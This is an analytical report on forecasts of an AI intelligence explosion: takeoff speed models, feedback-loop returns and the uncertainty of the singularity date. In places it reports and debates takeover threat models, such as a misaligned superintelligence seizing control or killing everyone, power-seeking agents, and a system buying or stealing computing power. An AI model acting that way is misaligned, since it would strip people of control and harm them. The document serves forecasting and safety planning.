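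However, we can't always tell which option that is without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. With one option, the agent can rule out any single outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. With another, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the rest at about 8%. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should take the first option, because it is then certain to avoid the bad one. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should take the second, because it gets a 25% chance instead of the 11% it would get from the first.

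The difficulty disappears when one option offers nearly complete control. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome would be in an excellent position whether its goals were easy or hard to satisfy. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most informative about systems with a good chance of near-absolute power. It might be of little use for prediction in a world with many rivals, where seeking power was risky and required sacrifices. The forecast would then depend on the explosion's trajectory, specifically on whether it left one system far ahead of everyone else.

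One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings, so each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. He expects agents to compete at least partly when they want different things and won't defer to each other. But he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he allows that they might reliably turn out either not to want power or to use it well.

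Tarsney also says that a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. He is right, but a chance that high would justify precautions without making the outcome predictable.

### Decisions along the way

If developers can influence an AI system's goals, the outcome for people depends partly on what the developers do. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can do this reliably. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for reproducing but produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think the comparison is misleading because evolution could change only our genes, which don't contain what we learn in our lifetimes, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a network. They suggest that upbringing is a closer parallel, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn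 it too. If they are right, an AI system's goals are more predictable than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but its effect on people depends more on how developers train it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the outcome would not depend on alignment alone. An explosion would force people to make decisions that might be hard to reverse, for example about new weapons, the legal rights of digital beings and who owns resources in space. They also warn that an AI system that faithfully did what its owner wanted could help that person seize power, so the outcome would still depend on who the owner was.

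The speed of the explosion could itself change what people decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. They note that this would have changed more than the timing of events, because people can't think ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

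Some such decisions can't wait until a superintelligence can advise on them. An agreement to share power, for instance, is easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up with the most power. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, two intelligence explosions that reached the same level of capability could leave people in very different situations because of what governments had agreed beforehand.

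Yudkowsky and Soares would say that few of these decisions matter if a misaligned superintelligence takes over. In their view, engineers can still correct an AI system's goals until it is strong enough to kill everyone, after which a single failure is final. Techniques that worked on weaker systems may not work after that point, much as a spacecraft that passes its tests on Earth may still fail near Mars.

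Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp gap. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend some time in a similar middle range, where people could notice problems and fix them. Kraus also thinks a clean break is far from certain, and doubts that society would ignore years of visible disruption.

The middle range would help more the longer it lasted. If AI systems passed through it in about three months, the time the last four doublings take in Chan and colleagues' calculation, engineers might manage only one or two rounds of testing and correction. If it took ten years, they could manage dozens. The claim that people will get only one try is therefore partly a forecast about the trajectory, so it can't support the view that the outcome is easier to predict than the trajectory.

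### Transformation and survival

Barnett accepts that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict, and he doesn't disagree with Yudkowsky if the claim is only that superintelligence is possible, that somebody will eventually build it, and that we should be careful. But he hasn't found a reasonable defence of applying the saying about endpoints to a forecast of doom. As he understands it, several people at MIRI put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless there is a global pause, while he puts it below 20%.

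One commenter who replied to him is fairly confident that agents of some kind will eventually transform most of the universe, but doesn't know whether they will be people, AI systems that share our values, or AI systems that don't. The commenter makes no prediction about who will benefit, and considers not knowing how to get a good result reason enough for caution.

The forecast of doom needs more premises. Kraus thinks it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI system would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman one. Someone who is 95% sure of the pessimistic answer to each, given the ones before, should put the chance of catastrophe at 86%. Someone who is 70% sure of each should put it at 34%. A difference in confidence about each premise therefore becomes a larger disagreement about the result. According to another commenter in the discussion,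 Soares says his own case doesn't depend on a single chain like this, because things could go wrong in several separate ways. That would make his high estimate more robust, but only if each of those ways is likely enough on its own.

People use the word "doom" for different outcomes, which obscures further disagreements. *Varieties of Doom* reports that its writer used to answer 12% when asked for a probability of doom, while feeling that the word conflated several different things. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but more controversy about whether people would die out. A forecast of AI control does not imply a forecast of extinction, because an AI system that took control of the planet might still leave people alive.

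Barnett expects people to hand control to AI systems gradually and retire from most work, and he thinks the main risks come well after that. He also expects AI to greatly reduce mortality and make people far richer. He and MIRI both expect AI systems to run much of the world, but they disagree about whether that would be good for people.

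## Published forecasts of the speed

Forecasters disagree about how long takeoff would last. The disagreement predates the growth models and began as a dispute over whether one small project could suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world.

### Hanson's toolmakers

In November 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a long exchange of blog posts on whether AI would "foom", their word for improving its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, with a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. He wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and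 that no more than three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy much.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. A few years later he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

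Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak to be a fair test. Better software helped the team work, but it didn't improve their brains. An AI that improved its own thinking would also become better at making the next improvement.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what would determine the size of a leader's advantage. Rivals stay closer together when information leaks, when they share standards and when they need each other's products, but the gap widens when success depends on a few crucial design choices. Hanson expected leaks to keep rivals close, so that AI would speed up the whole economy. Yudkowsky thought a single project could pull far ahead.

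So far the leaders have stayed fairly close together. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the best Chinese models about four months behind the best American ones on one index, though it says the index may understate the gap. This favours Hanson, but a four-month lag would matter more in an accelerating loop. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, a rival following the same path four months behind would begin with about half the leader's software quality and end with about a twentieth. So one project could pull far ahead without a sudden jump, unless its rivals copied it.

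### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the dispute more exact by asking what return an AI system gets when it uses its abilities to improve itself. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to k new ones. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

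In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached a k of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return per round would have been the same, but the rounds would have been so much shorter that growth would have been about 1,200 times faster. Anyone forecasting a takeoff therefore needs to know both the return per round and how long each round takes.

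Yudkowsky described three possible futures for AI. In the "fizzle", each gain in performance takes exponentially more effort than the last, so millions of artificial geniuses accomplish little more than one would. In the "combustion", which he attributed to Hanson without Hanson's confirmation, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy until output doubles in a month to a year. In the "explosion", one system improves its own software, buys or steals more computing power, and soon has abilities that nobody else can match.

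Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, which suggests that gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder to find. But evolution worked on brains by trial and error, and engineers working on AI may meet different difficulties. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could calculate how much further improvement each improvement in AI would produce, the way Fermi had calculated how many further fissions each fission in uranium would cause. He proposed that each side of the debate draw the returns it assumed as a curve, so that historical evidence could refute some of the curves.

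Even forecasters who predicted a slow takeoff expected very fast growth. An economy that doubled every year would grow more in a decade than the real one has since the Middle Ages. The terms "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" are therefore unclear unless the forecaster gives a number.

### Whether a slower acceleration comes first

In 2018, Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. On that forecast, people would see several years of unusually fast growth before the most dramatic part began. Yudkowsky expected AI to have rather little effect on world output until it passed a critical threshold, after which it would no longer need the human economy.

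Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in September 2021, in an online discussion with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Christiano said that AI would develop like semiconductors, cars, solar panels and nearly every other important technology, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to expect it to develop like nuclear weapons. Christiano argued that inventions usually start out small and unimpressive, and that by the time they matter, a whole industry is improving them in predictable steps. Even the atomic bomb, he said, took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. Yudkowsky answered that the Wright brothers' aeroplane would be as good an example as the bomb. Christiano replied that people had to improve the aeroplane a lot before it mattered.

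Programs that play the game of Go had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year when DeepMind, an AI company, entered the field. Its AlphaZero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best system of 2012, so about five years had brought 16 years of progress at the earlier rate. Christiano first estimated that this was about five years ahead of the trend, then raised his estimate to about ten. He still thought Go was a poor guide to AI in general, because so few people had worked on it before. He argued that jumps become rarer as a technology becomes more important and attracts more investment.

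Christiano's main argument was about the feedback loop in which AI systems make further AI progress without human help. He saw no reason why their ability to do this, which could be measured, should go from almost nothing to overwhelming in under a year. AI would do the research moderately well before it did it very well, and that would already speed up progress. Yudkowsky replied that nearly complete systems can be nearly useless. He argued that a car that drives itself well in 99% of situations is worth little, and that someone with 95% of the technology for an artificial bacterium doesn't get 95% of the effect, or even 10%.

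AI research in 2026 looks more like what Christiano described. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated in August that AI was already making programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast, though it could not replace them. Partial automation has therefore been more useful in AI research than in driving. A jump could still come later, and Christiano's forecast about the world economy has not yet been tested.

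### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how much progress an intelligence explosion would produce in its first year. Their simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies the company's research labour by 900. From then on, the number of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal.

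The simulation has four inputs. The first is the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves as soon as the AI researchers arrive. It ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. The second is r, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, and the third is the distance to the software ceiling, which ranges from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The fourth and least important is how much researchers gain from working in parallel.

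A short program then adds up the doubling times, with r falling as software nears the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden ran it many times, drawing each input at random from its range. Each doubling within an input's range was equally likely, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 was as likely as one between 16 and 32.

In about 60% of the runs of Davidson and Houlden's model, AI made at least three years of progress within one year, and in about 40% it did so within four months. It made at least ten years of progress within one year in about 20% of the runs, and within four months in about 10%. A "year of progress" means what AI achieved in a recent year from better software and more computing power together. Davidson and Houlden assume that each contributed half, so with a fixed number of chips, software has to advance six years to give three years of overall progress.

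The forecast therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up. An eightfold speed-up in software makes overall progress four times as fast on the first day, before any acceleration. The company will then make three years of progress within a year unless its pace drops considerably. At the bottom of the range, software improves twice as fast as before, which only makes up for the missing growth in computing power, so AI progresses at its old pace.

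Most of the evidence for that input is people's estimates. Five AI researchers estimated that so much extra labour would speed up AI progress 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. When the same five estimated the separate sources of the speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the average rose to 14. So the average differed almost threefold depending on how the question was asked. Because software accounts for only half of overall progress, Davidson and Houlden convert these averages to software speed-ups of 10 and 28 times.

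Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so fitting ten years of progress into one would take about ten orders of magnitude of software improvement. In many runs, the limit on software improvement is lower than that. Thirty years of progress would take thirty orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than 3 times faster than in recent years and might be more than 10 times faster. They don't expect it to be 30 times faster without a major new paradigm, meaning a way of building AI that brings large gains without a matching rise in effective compute.

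The broad conclusion also held in two other versions. In one, the company uses part of its software progress to shorten its training runs. In the other, automation builds up gradually, starting with today's AI.

### The guesses inside the simulation

One reader complained in an online discussion that the paper looked far more rigorous than its evidence justified. For example, one of its guesses is that a learning algorithm better than the brain's might bring a 3- to 30-fold gain. The reader asked why the top of that range was not 300, or 3 million, since known physics hardly limits it. People who saw the probabilities but not the forty pages behind them would assume the numbers came from measurements.

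The authors answered that the model was very simple and that the paper was long only because they had tried to estimate each input in several ways. They said that without the simulation they would have understood the consequences of their own guesses less well, and nobody else could have tried different guesses. But they accepted that the estimate of the ceiling was especially speculative and that its uncertainty was "way bigger" than the range they had used. They also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim.

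The reader is right about the ceiling, but the criticism weakens the estimate for ten years of progress in one year more than the estimate for three. A higher ceiling would make ten years more likely, so the figure of 20% could be much too low. It would have less effect on the chance of three years, because three orders of magnitude is well below even the lowest ceiling that Davidson and Houlden consider. That chance depends more on r and on the initial speed-up, for which there is at least some evidence. The 60% still summarises two people's judgement, since running a simulation thousands of times shows what their guesses imply but doesn't add any information about AI.

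### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

The best-known forecast of takeoff comes from AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the story, AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence between March and December 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, give the reasoning behind this part of it. (Eli Lifland is another of the scenario's authors.)

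The forecast divides takeoff into steps between four kinds of AI. A superhuman coder does the work of a company's best programmer 30 times faster, and the company can afford to run 30 copies of it for every human researcher. A superhuman AI researcher can also decide which experiments are worth doing, and a superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at this than any person. Superintelligence is vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task.

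For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long human researchers would need if they had no help from AI and no additional computing power. They then estimate how much AI would speed up the work at the beginning and end of the step. If the speed-up rises exponentially as the work proceeds, their central estimates give these times:

| Step | Time for human researchers alone | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Resulting time |
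|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 1.9 months |

On these figures, AI systems do 118 years of human research in a little over ten months. The full simulation gives a longer median, about 13 months, because it also includes the chance that a step is far harder than expected.

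The speed-ups look modest compared with the abilities that produce them. For example, the superhuman coder makes programming perhaps 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, because researchers must still wait for experiments and decide what to try next. The human-only times are much harder to defend than the speed-ups. The 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the interval for the whole takeoff from three months to more than seventy years. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

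In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland calls the human-only times the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask about them. Nobody has experience of spending 95 years on the step from one superhuman machine to another.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced this forecast with a new one in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model no longer needs estimates of human-only time and allows the supply of chips to grow. It has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until there is an "automated coder" that could replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until human researchers are no longer needed. In the third, AI advances to superintelligence and eventually to the limits of intelligence.

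Research taste matters most in the fastest takeoffs. Lifland recalls that in the model even unlimited coding labour speeds up research by a factor of only about 15, because a company has a limited number of chips for running experiments. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so its benefits are much less limited by the number of chips.

The feedback loop works as follows. When software becomes ten times more efficient, AI's taste improves enough to multiply research effort by 10^M. But each further tenfold gain in efficiency requires 10^β times as much accumulated research as the one before. Progress accelerates through taste alone if M is greater than β, so r is M/β here. Each doubling of research speed takes

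2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

With Lifland's central estimates, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took only about 0.7 times as long as the last, for an r of about 2. The group had moved from expecting taste to drive an accelerating explosion to thinking that it probably would not. Doublings still get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and takeoff can be quick even when they don't, because companies keep adding chips and improving their automated coders.

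Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. Nobody had published measurements of that rate, so the group looked at how fast AI had moved through the range of human ability in other fields. It also asked people how much more a top researcher learns from each experiment than a typical one does. These are better questions than how long a century of research would take, but AI's progress in other fields may be a poor guide to its progress in taste.

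Lifland's version of the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance that it takes under three years. He raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model omits AI's effect on chip design, manufacturing and the wider economy. In the podcast he puts the median at two years and the 80th percentile at about ten.

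The group revised its forecasts twice in the first eight months of 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This changed when he expected it to arrive, not how long he expected takeoff to last. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its model treats coding and research taste as a single skill, so METR claims to forecast only when automated research will arrive.

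The August update did change the takeoff model. The model had previously let a company benefit from new algorithms without taking time to train a new AI system with them. Adding the training time made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely, which is consistent with Ord's argument about generation time. Lifland also raised his estimate of how fast AI improves at research taste, based on new evidence, and this had the opposite effect. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast for this update, thought the model might still be missing delays like training time, so he set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of his simulations.

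The update also states that all these forecasts assume companies go as fast as they technically can. A government-ordered pause would lengthen takeoff without showing that the model was wrong. The group also checked AI 2027 against events and found that they were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. But the group could check only the years before takeoff, and no observation has yet tested the forecast that begins with the superhuman coder.

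### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

The forecasts begin and end at different events, so their durations measure different things.

| Forecast | Starting event | Finishing event | Median duration | Range | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation, at today's pace | Software improves ten times faster | 17 months (a single calculation) | Under 9 months to 31 months, for an r from 1.9 down to 1.2 | No jump in speed at the start |
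| Davidson and Houlden | 30 fast AI systems for each researcher | Three years of overall progress | Between 4 months and 1 year | 40% chance of 4 months or less; 60% chance of 1 year or less | The initial speed-up |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | 3 months to over 70 years (80% interval) | The time human researchers would need |
| Lifland in AXRP | Automated coder | AI as good as top experts at nearly everything | 1.25 years | Not given | How fast research taste improves |
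| Lifland in AXRP | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 2 years | 80% chance of about 10 years or less | How fast research taste improves |

The choice of endpoint can change a forecast of takeoff speed as much as the choice of forecaster. In the AI 2027 forecast, the median time from the superhuman coder is 4 months to the superhuman AI researcher, 8 months to the superintelligent AI researcher and 13 months to superintelligence. Someone could accurately quote any of these as the AI 2027 forecast of "takeoff".

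The starting event matters just as much. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, while Davidson and Houlden start with a jump in speed. If Chan and colleagues had begun with an eightfold jump, every doubling would have been eight times shorter, and their forecast would have fallen from 17 months to about two. Their estimate of r is higher than Davidson and Houlden's central value, so the longer duration doesn't mean they are more sceptical about acceleration.

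Subtracting one median forecast date from another can also mislead readers. Lifland's median dates for the automated coder and for AI at the level of top experts are about three years apart, yet his median for the time between them is 1.25 years. Suppose one milestone is equally likely to be 2, 5 or 10 years away, and the next is equally likely to follow six months, one year or five years later. The median time between them is one year, but the median date of the second milestone is 7 years away, two years after that of the first, because a long delay either before the first milestone or between the two pushes it back.

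Forecasts of the same events still differ somewhat. The AI 2027 forecast gives about a 50% chance that superintelligence follows the superhuman coder within roughly a year, and the AI Futures Model gives 38%. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that their model gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median. So part of the spread comes from different views about how AI research works, though these three figures are closer together than the ranges in the table might suggest.

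The forecasts are also not independent. Lifland worked on two of the three models. Davidson and Houlden used interviews from the AI 2027 project as evidence for their initial speed-up, and Davidson is a co-author of Chan and colleagues' paper. If this small group has overlooked something, several of the forecasts will probably be wrong in the same direction, as they were about training time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends that independent institutions test such models as critically as others test climate and economic models.

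The simulations also don't resolve the two older disputes. They follow one leading company, so they can't show whether its rivals would keep up, as Hanson expected. Their equations make AI improve smoothly, which rules out the kind of sudden jump Yudkowsky described. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that for this reason they probably underestimate the chance of extreme results in both directions.

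Sarma and colleagues found that different definitions explain only some of the disagreement about advanced AI, since people in the same organisation with the same data often reach very different conclusions. The AI Futures Project is an example. In its December model, takeoff tends to be faster if the automated coder arrives early, because the same favourable assumptions speed up both. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because if AI arrives late, companies will have accumulated vast numbers of chips and takeoff might be extremely fast.

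## Why the date stays uncertain even if the explosion is certain

Forecasts of takeoff differ partly because forecasters choose different inputs. If everyone agreed on the inputs, the growth equation would give a single date, because it treats research as steady progress. But real research is uneven, because it depends on when somebody has a good idea and whether the experiment works. Li and colleagues add this randomness to the equation and calculate how much it widens the range of possible dates.

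### Improvements that arrive at random

In their model, software quality A stays the same until an improvement arrives and multiplies it by 1 + h. A 1% improvement has an h of 0.01, and a doubling has an h of 1. Improvements arrive at random, at an average rate of

κ · A^ε,

where κ is a constant and ε is the growth exponent, λ − β. Each wait has a constant hazard, so having already waited two months for an improvement tells us nothing about how much longer it will take. About one wait in twenty is shorter than 5% of the average, and about one in twenty is longer than three times the average. Li and colleagues call this a "Good process", after I. J. Good.

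If ε is positive, each improvement raises the arrival rate, so the next wait is shorter on average. Suppose every improvement is a doubling, the first takes 4.5 months on average, and ε is 0.39. The average waits then equal the doubling times in Chan and colleagues' calculation, and infinitely many of them add up to 19.0 months. If ε is zero or negative, the waits never get shorter on average, and their total is infinite.

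The paper's central result is that A reaches infinity at a finite date with probability 1 if r is above 1, and with probability 0 if r is 1 or less. This holds for any value of κ and for improvements of any size, even if the sizes vary at random. In the model, chance affects only when the explosion happens.

Li and colleagues use "explosion" to mean the singularity itself, but more realistic events are just as hard to date. In the doubling example, the ninth doubling arrives after an average of 17.3 months, which is Chan and colleagues' date for a tenfold speed-up. The standard deviation is about seven months.

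An r above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast start, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes a separate model with a similar threshold. In that model, plentiful computing power or human effort can make progress fast even below the threshold, while a system above it can at first speed up too slowly to stand out from ordinary acceleration.

### How the size of improvements affects the date

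The table shows what happens if ε is 0.39 and software starts out improving at an average pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. Only the size of the improvements differs between the rows.

| Size of each improvement | Average first wait | Average date of the singularity (months) | 5% to 95% range (months) | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | Negligible |
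| 10% | 19 days | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| A doubling | 4.5 months | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| A tenfold jump | 15 months | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

With 1% improvements, chance barely affects the date, because it takes about 70 of them to double software quality and the long waits largely cancel out the short ones. With tenfold jumps, the first wait takes up 15 of the 25 months on average and accounts for 83% of the variance in the date. A company that got its first breakthrough after three months would probably finish much earlier than one that needed three years, even if both had the same r.

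The ranges also extend further above the average than below it. An early singularity requires several short waits in a row, but one long wait near the beginning is enough to make it late.

On these figures, the old dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky also matters for predicting the date. Someone who knew r could date the singularity to within a couple of months if AI advances in many small steps, as Christiano expects of important technologies, but only to within a range of several years if it advances through a few large breakthroughs. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, and Li and colleagues point out that h has no direct empirical counterpart.

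The doubling row applies only if each doubling arrives all at once. People measure today's progress in doublings, but that alone doesn't mean the row describes it. The wait for a single breakthrough has a standard deviation as large as its average. If a doubling instead consists of seventy 1% improvements, the standard deviation of its length is only about 12% of the average.

Real improvements also differ in size, which makes the date less predictable. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given average date and current rate of arrival, equal-sized improvements produce the smallest spread. For example, the standard deviation in the doubling row is 7 months. It can rise to about 9 months if the average stays at 19 months but the improvements are a mixture of many small ones and occasional very large ones.

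The dates in the table, unlike the relative spread, depend on how we match the model to today's pace. Li and colleagues match the average growth in the logarithm of A, so a tenfold jump counts as a little over three doublings. If they had matched the average growth in A itself, tenfold jumps would have to be about four times rarer, and the average date in the last row would move from 25 months to more than eight years. So the table is much better evidence that large improvements widen the range than that they make a singularity within a year more likely.

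### A forecast that never gets relatively sharper

In calendar time, the uncertainty about the date shrinks as the singularity approaches, but only as fast as the time remaining. If improvements are doublings and ε is 0.39, the time left at any point before the singularity is on average 4.2 times the current average wait for the next doubling, with a 5% to 95% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times that wait. These multiples are the same at the start and after the twentieth doubling.

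The date stays uncertain because each improvement shortens all later waits by the same proportion. After a doubling, the rest of the process is therefore a scaled-down copy of the whole, with the same relative uncertainty. Waiting doesn't help predict the date either, because the chance of the next improvement arriving at any moment stays the same however long the wait has lasted.

Even a forecaster who knows every parameter of the model has to keep revising the date. At the start, the forecaster expects the singularity in 19 months. If the first doubling hasn't arrived after four months, the forecaster still expects the singularity to be 19 months away, so the expected date has moved four months later. When the doubling arrives, the expected time left drops immediately to 14.5 months. The expected date keeps moving later between doublings and jumping earlier at each one until the end, and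 no forecaster with the same information could have a smaller average squared error.

This makes it harder to plan a response. The table below applies Li and colleagues' formula to a response that takes twelve months to prepare.

| Doublings completed | Average wait for the next (months) | Average time left (months) | 5% to 95% range (months) | Chance that a response started now is ready in time |
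|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 86% |
| 1 | 3.4 | 14.5 | 7.4 to 24.4 | 64% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 11.1 | 5.6 to 18.6 | 35% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 4.3 to 14.2 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 1.9 to 6.3 | Under 0.1% |

To have a 95% chance of being ready in time, someone would have to start preparing while the average doubling still took at least 5.6 months. The calculation starts at 4.5 months, so starting on the first day of full automation would already be too late for a 95% chance. Waiting two doublings to see whether progress is accelerating would lower the chance to about one in three.

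The size of each improvement also affects how early a response must start. With 1% improvements, a twelve-month response could wait until the doubling time had fallen to about 3.5 months. With tenfold jumps, it would have to start while the average pace was still equivalent to a doubling every 7.8 months. Li and colleagues conclude that a plan based on their model should depend on the current doubling time rather than a calendar date. This seems sensible even if the exact thresholds are wrong, because the timing of the response would then shift if takeoff came earlier or later than expected.

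A year may also be too short. According to Chan and colleagues, legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and would come too late if work began only after the dangerous capabilities arrived. In the doubling example, a three-year response would have to begin while a doubling still took almost 17 months. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to make preparations in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

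### When r itself is uncertain

So far, the calculations have assumed that r is 1.386. Nobody knows r that precisely, and small differences matter enormously when it is close to 1. If we leave out the random arrivals, the time to the singularity is

T = 1 / (ε · g),

where g is the growth rate of software at the start, 0.154 a month for a doubling time of 4.5 months. An ε of 0.39 gives 16.65 months. If ε were a tenth as large, the wait would be about 14 years, and if it were a hundredth as large, about 139 years. All three cases have an r above 1, so the singularity is equally certain in each.

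To estimate how this affects the date, Li and colleagues draw r from a log-normal distribution with 90% of its probability between 0.727 and 2.094, which is one of the estimates that Chan and colleagues report. Under this prior, the probability that r exceeds 1 is 0.743. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, but the wait is longer than five years in 15% of cases and longer than ten in 7.4%.

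Random arrivals alone would rarely produce such long waits. If r is known to be 1.386 and every improvement is a doubling, the chance of waiting more than five years is about 1 in 7,000. The long waits come almost entirely from values of r just above 1. A wait of more than ten years, for example, requires an r between 1 and about 1.054.

If all values of ε near zero are about equally likely, the average wait is infinite, even among the cases in which the singularity is certain. The chance that ε lies between 0.001 and 0.01 is a tenth of the chance that it lies between 0.01 and 0.1, but the typical wait is ten times as long. Each further tenfold step towards zero therefore adds about the same amount to the average, and there are infinitely many steps. The median is a much better summary, but it doesn't show the cases that take decades.

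The range that Li and colleagues use comes from Ho and Whitfill's estimate for computer vision. Fitting the same kind of distribution to their estimates for the other two fields, with everything else unchanged, gives quite different results:

| Field | 90% interval for r | Chance that r exceeds 1 | Median wait if it does | Chance of more than ten years if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.727 to 2.094 | 74% | 17.3 months | 7.4% |
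| Reinforcement learning | 0.380 to 2.708 | 51% | 12.8 months | 6.8% |
| Language models | 1.069 to 3.212 | 97% | 7.3 months | 1.4% |

Language models are the most relevant of the three, but Ho and Whitfill found that allowing for limited computing power could bring every central estimate below 1. This gives some support to Li and colleagues' cautious choice. The choice of evidence therefore changes the chance of a singularity at least as much as it changes the median date.

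Newer evidence also puts r close to the threshold. In Tadepalli's model, AI research can keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips only if AI systems become efficient enough, with each chip doing more and more research, and also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. If only efficiency improves fast, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. Expanding the range of automated tasks isn't enough by itself either, because the same chips have to cover more work and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

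Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. In another 37%, AI took over tasks quickly enough but efficiency improved too slowly. The lower of the two returns had a median of 0.99, almost exactly the threshold. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations draw their inputs from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

An estimate of r centred on 1 is about the worst case for predicting a date, because a singularity is then about as likely as not, and much of the probability falls on values just above 1, where the waits are longest. But better data could improve the forecast considerably. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether Tadepalli's model produces an explosion, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest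 fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

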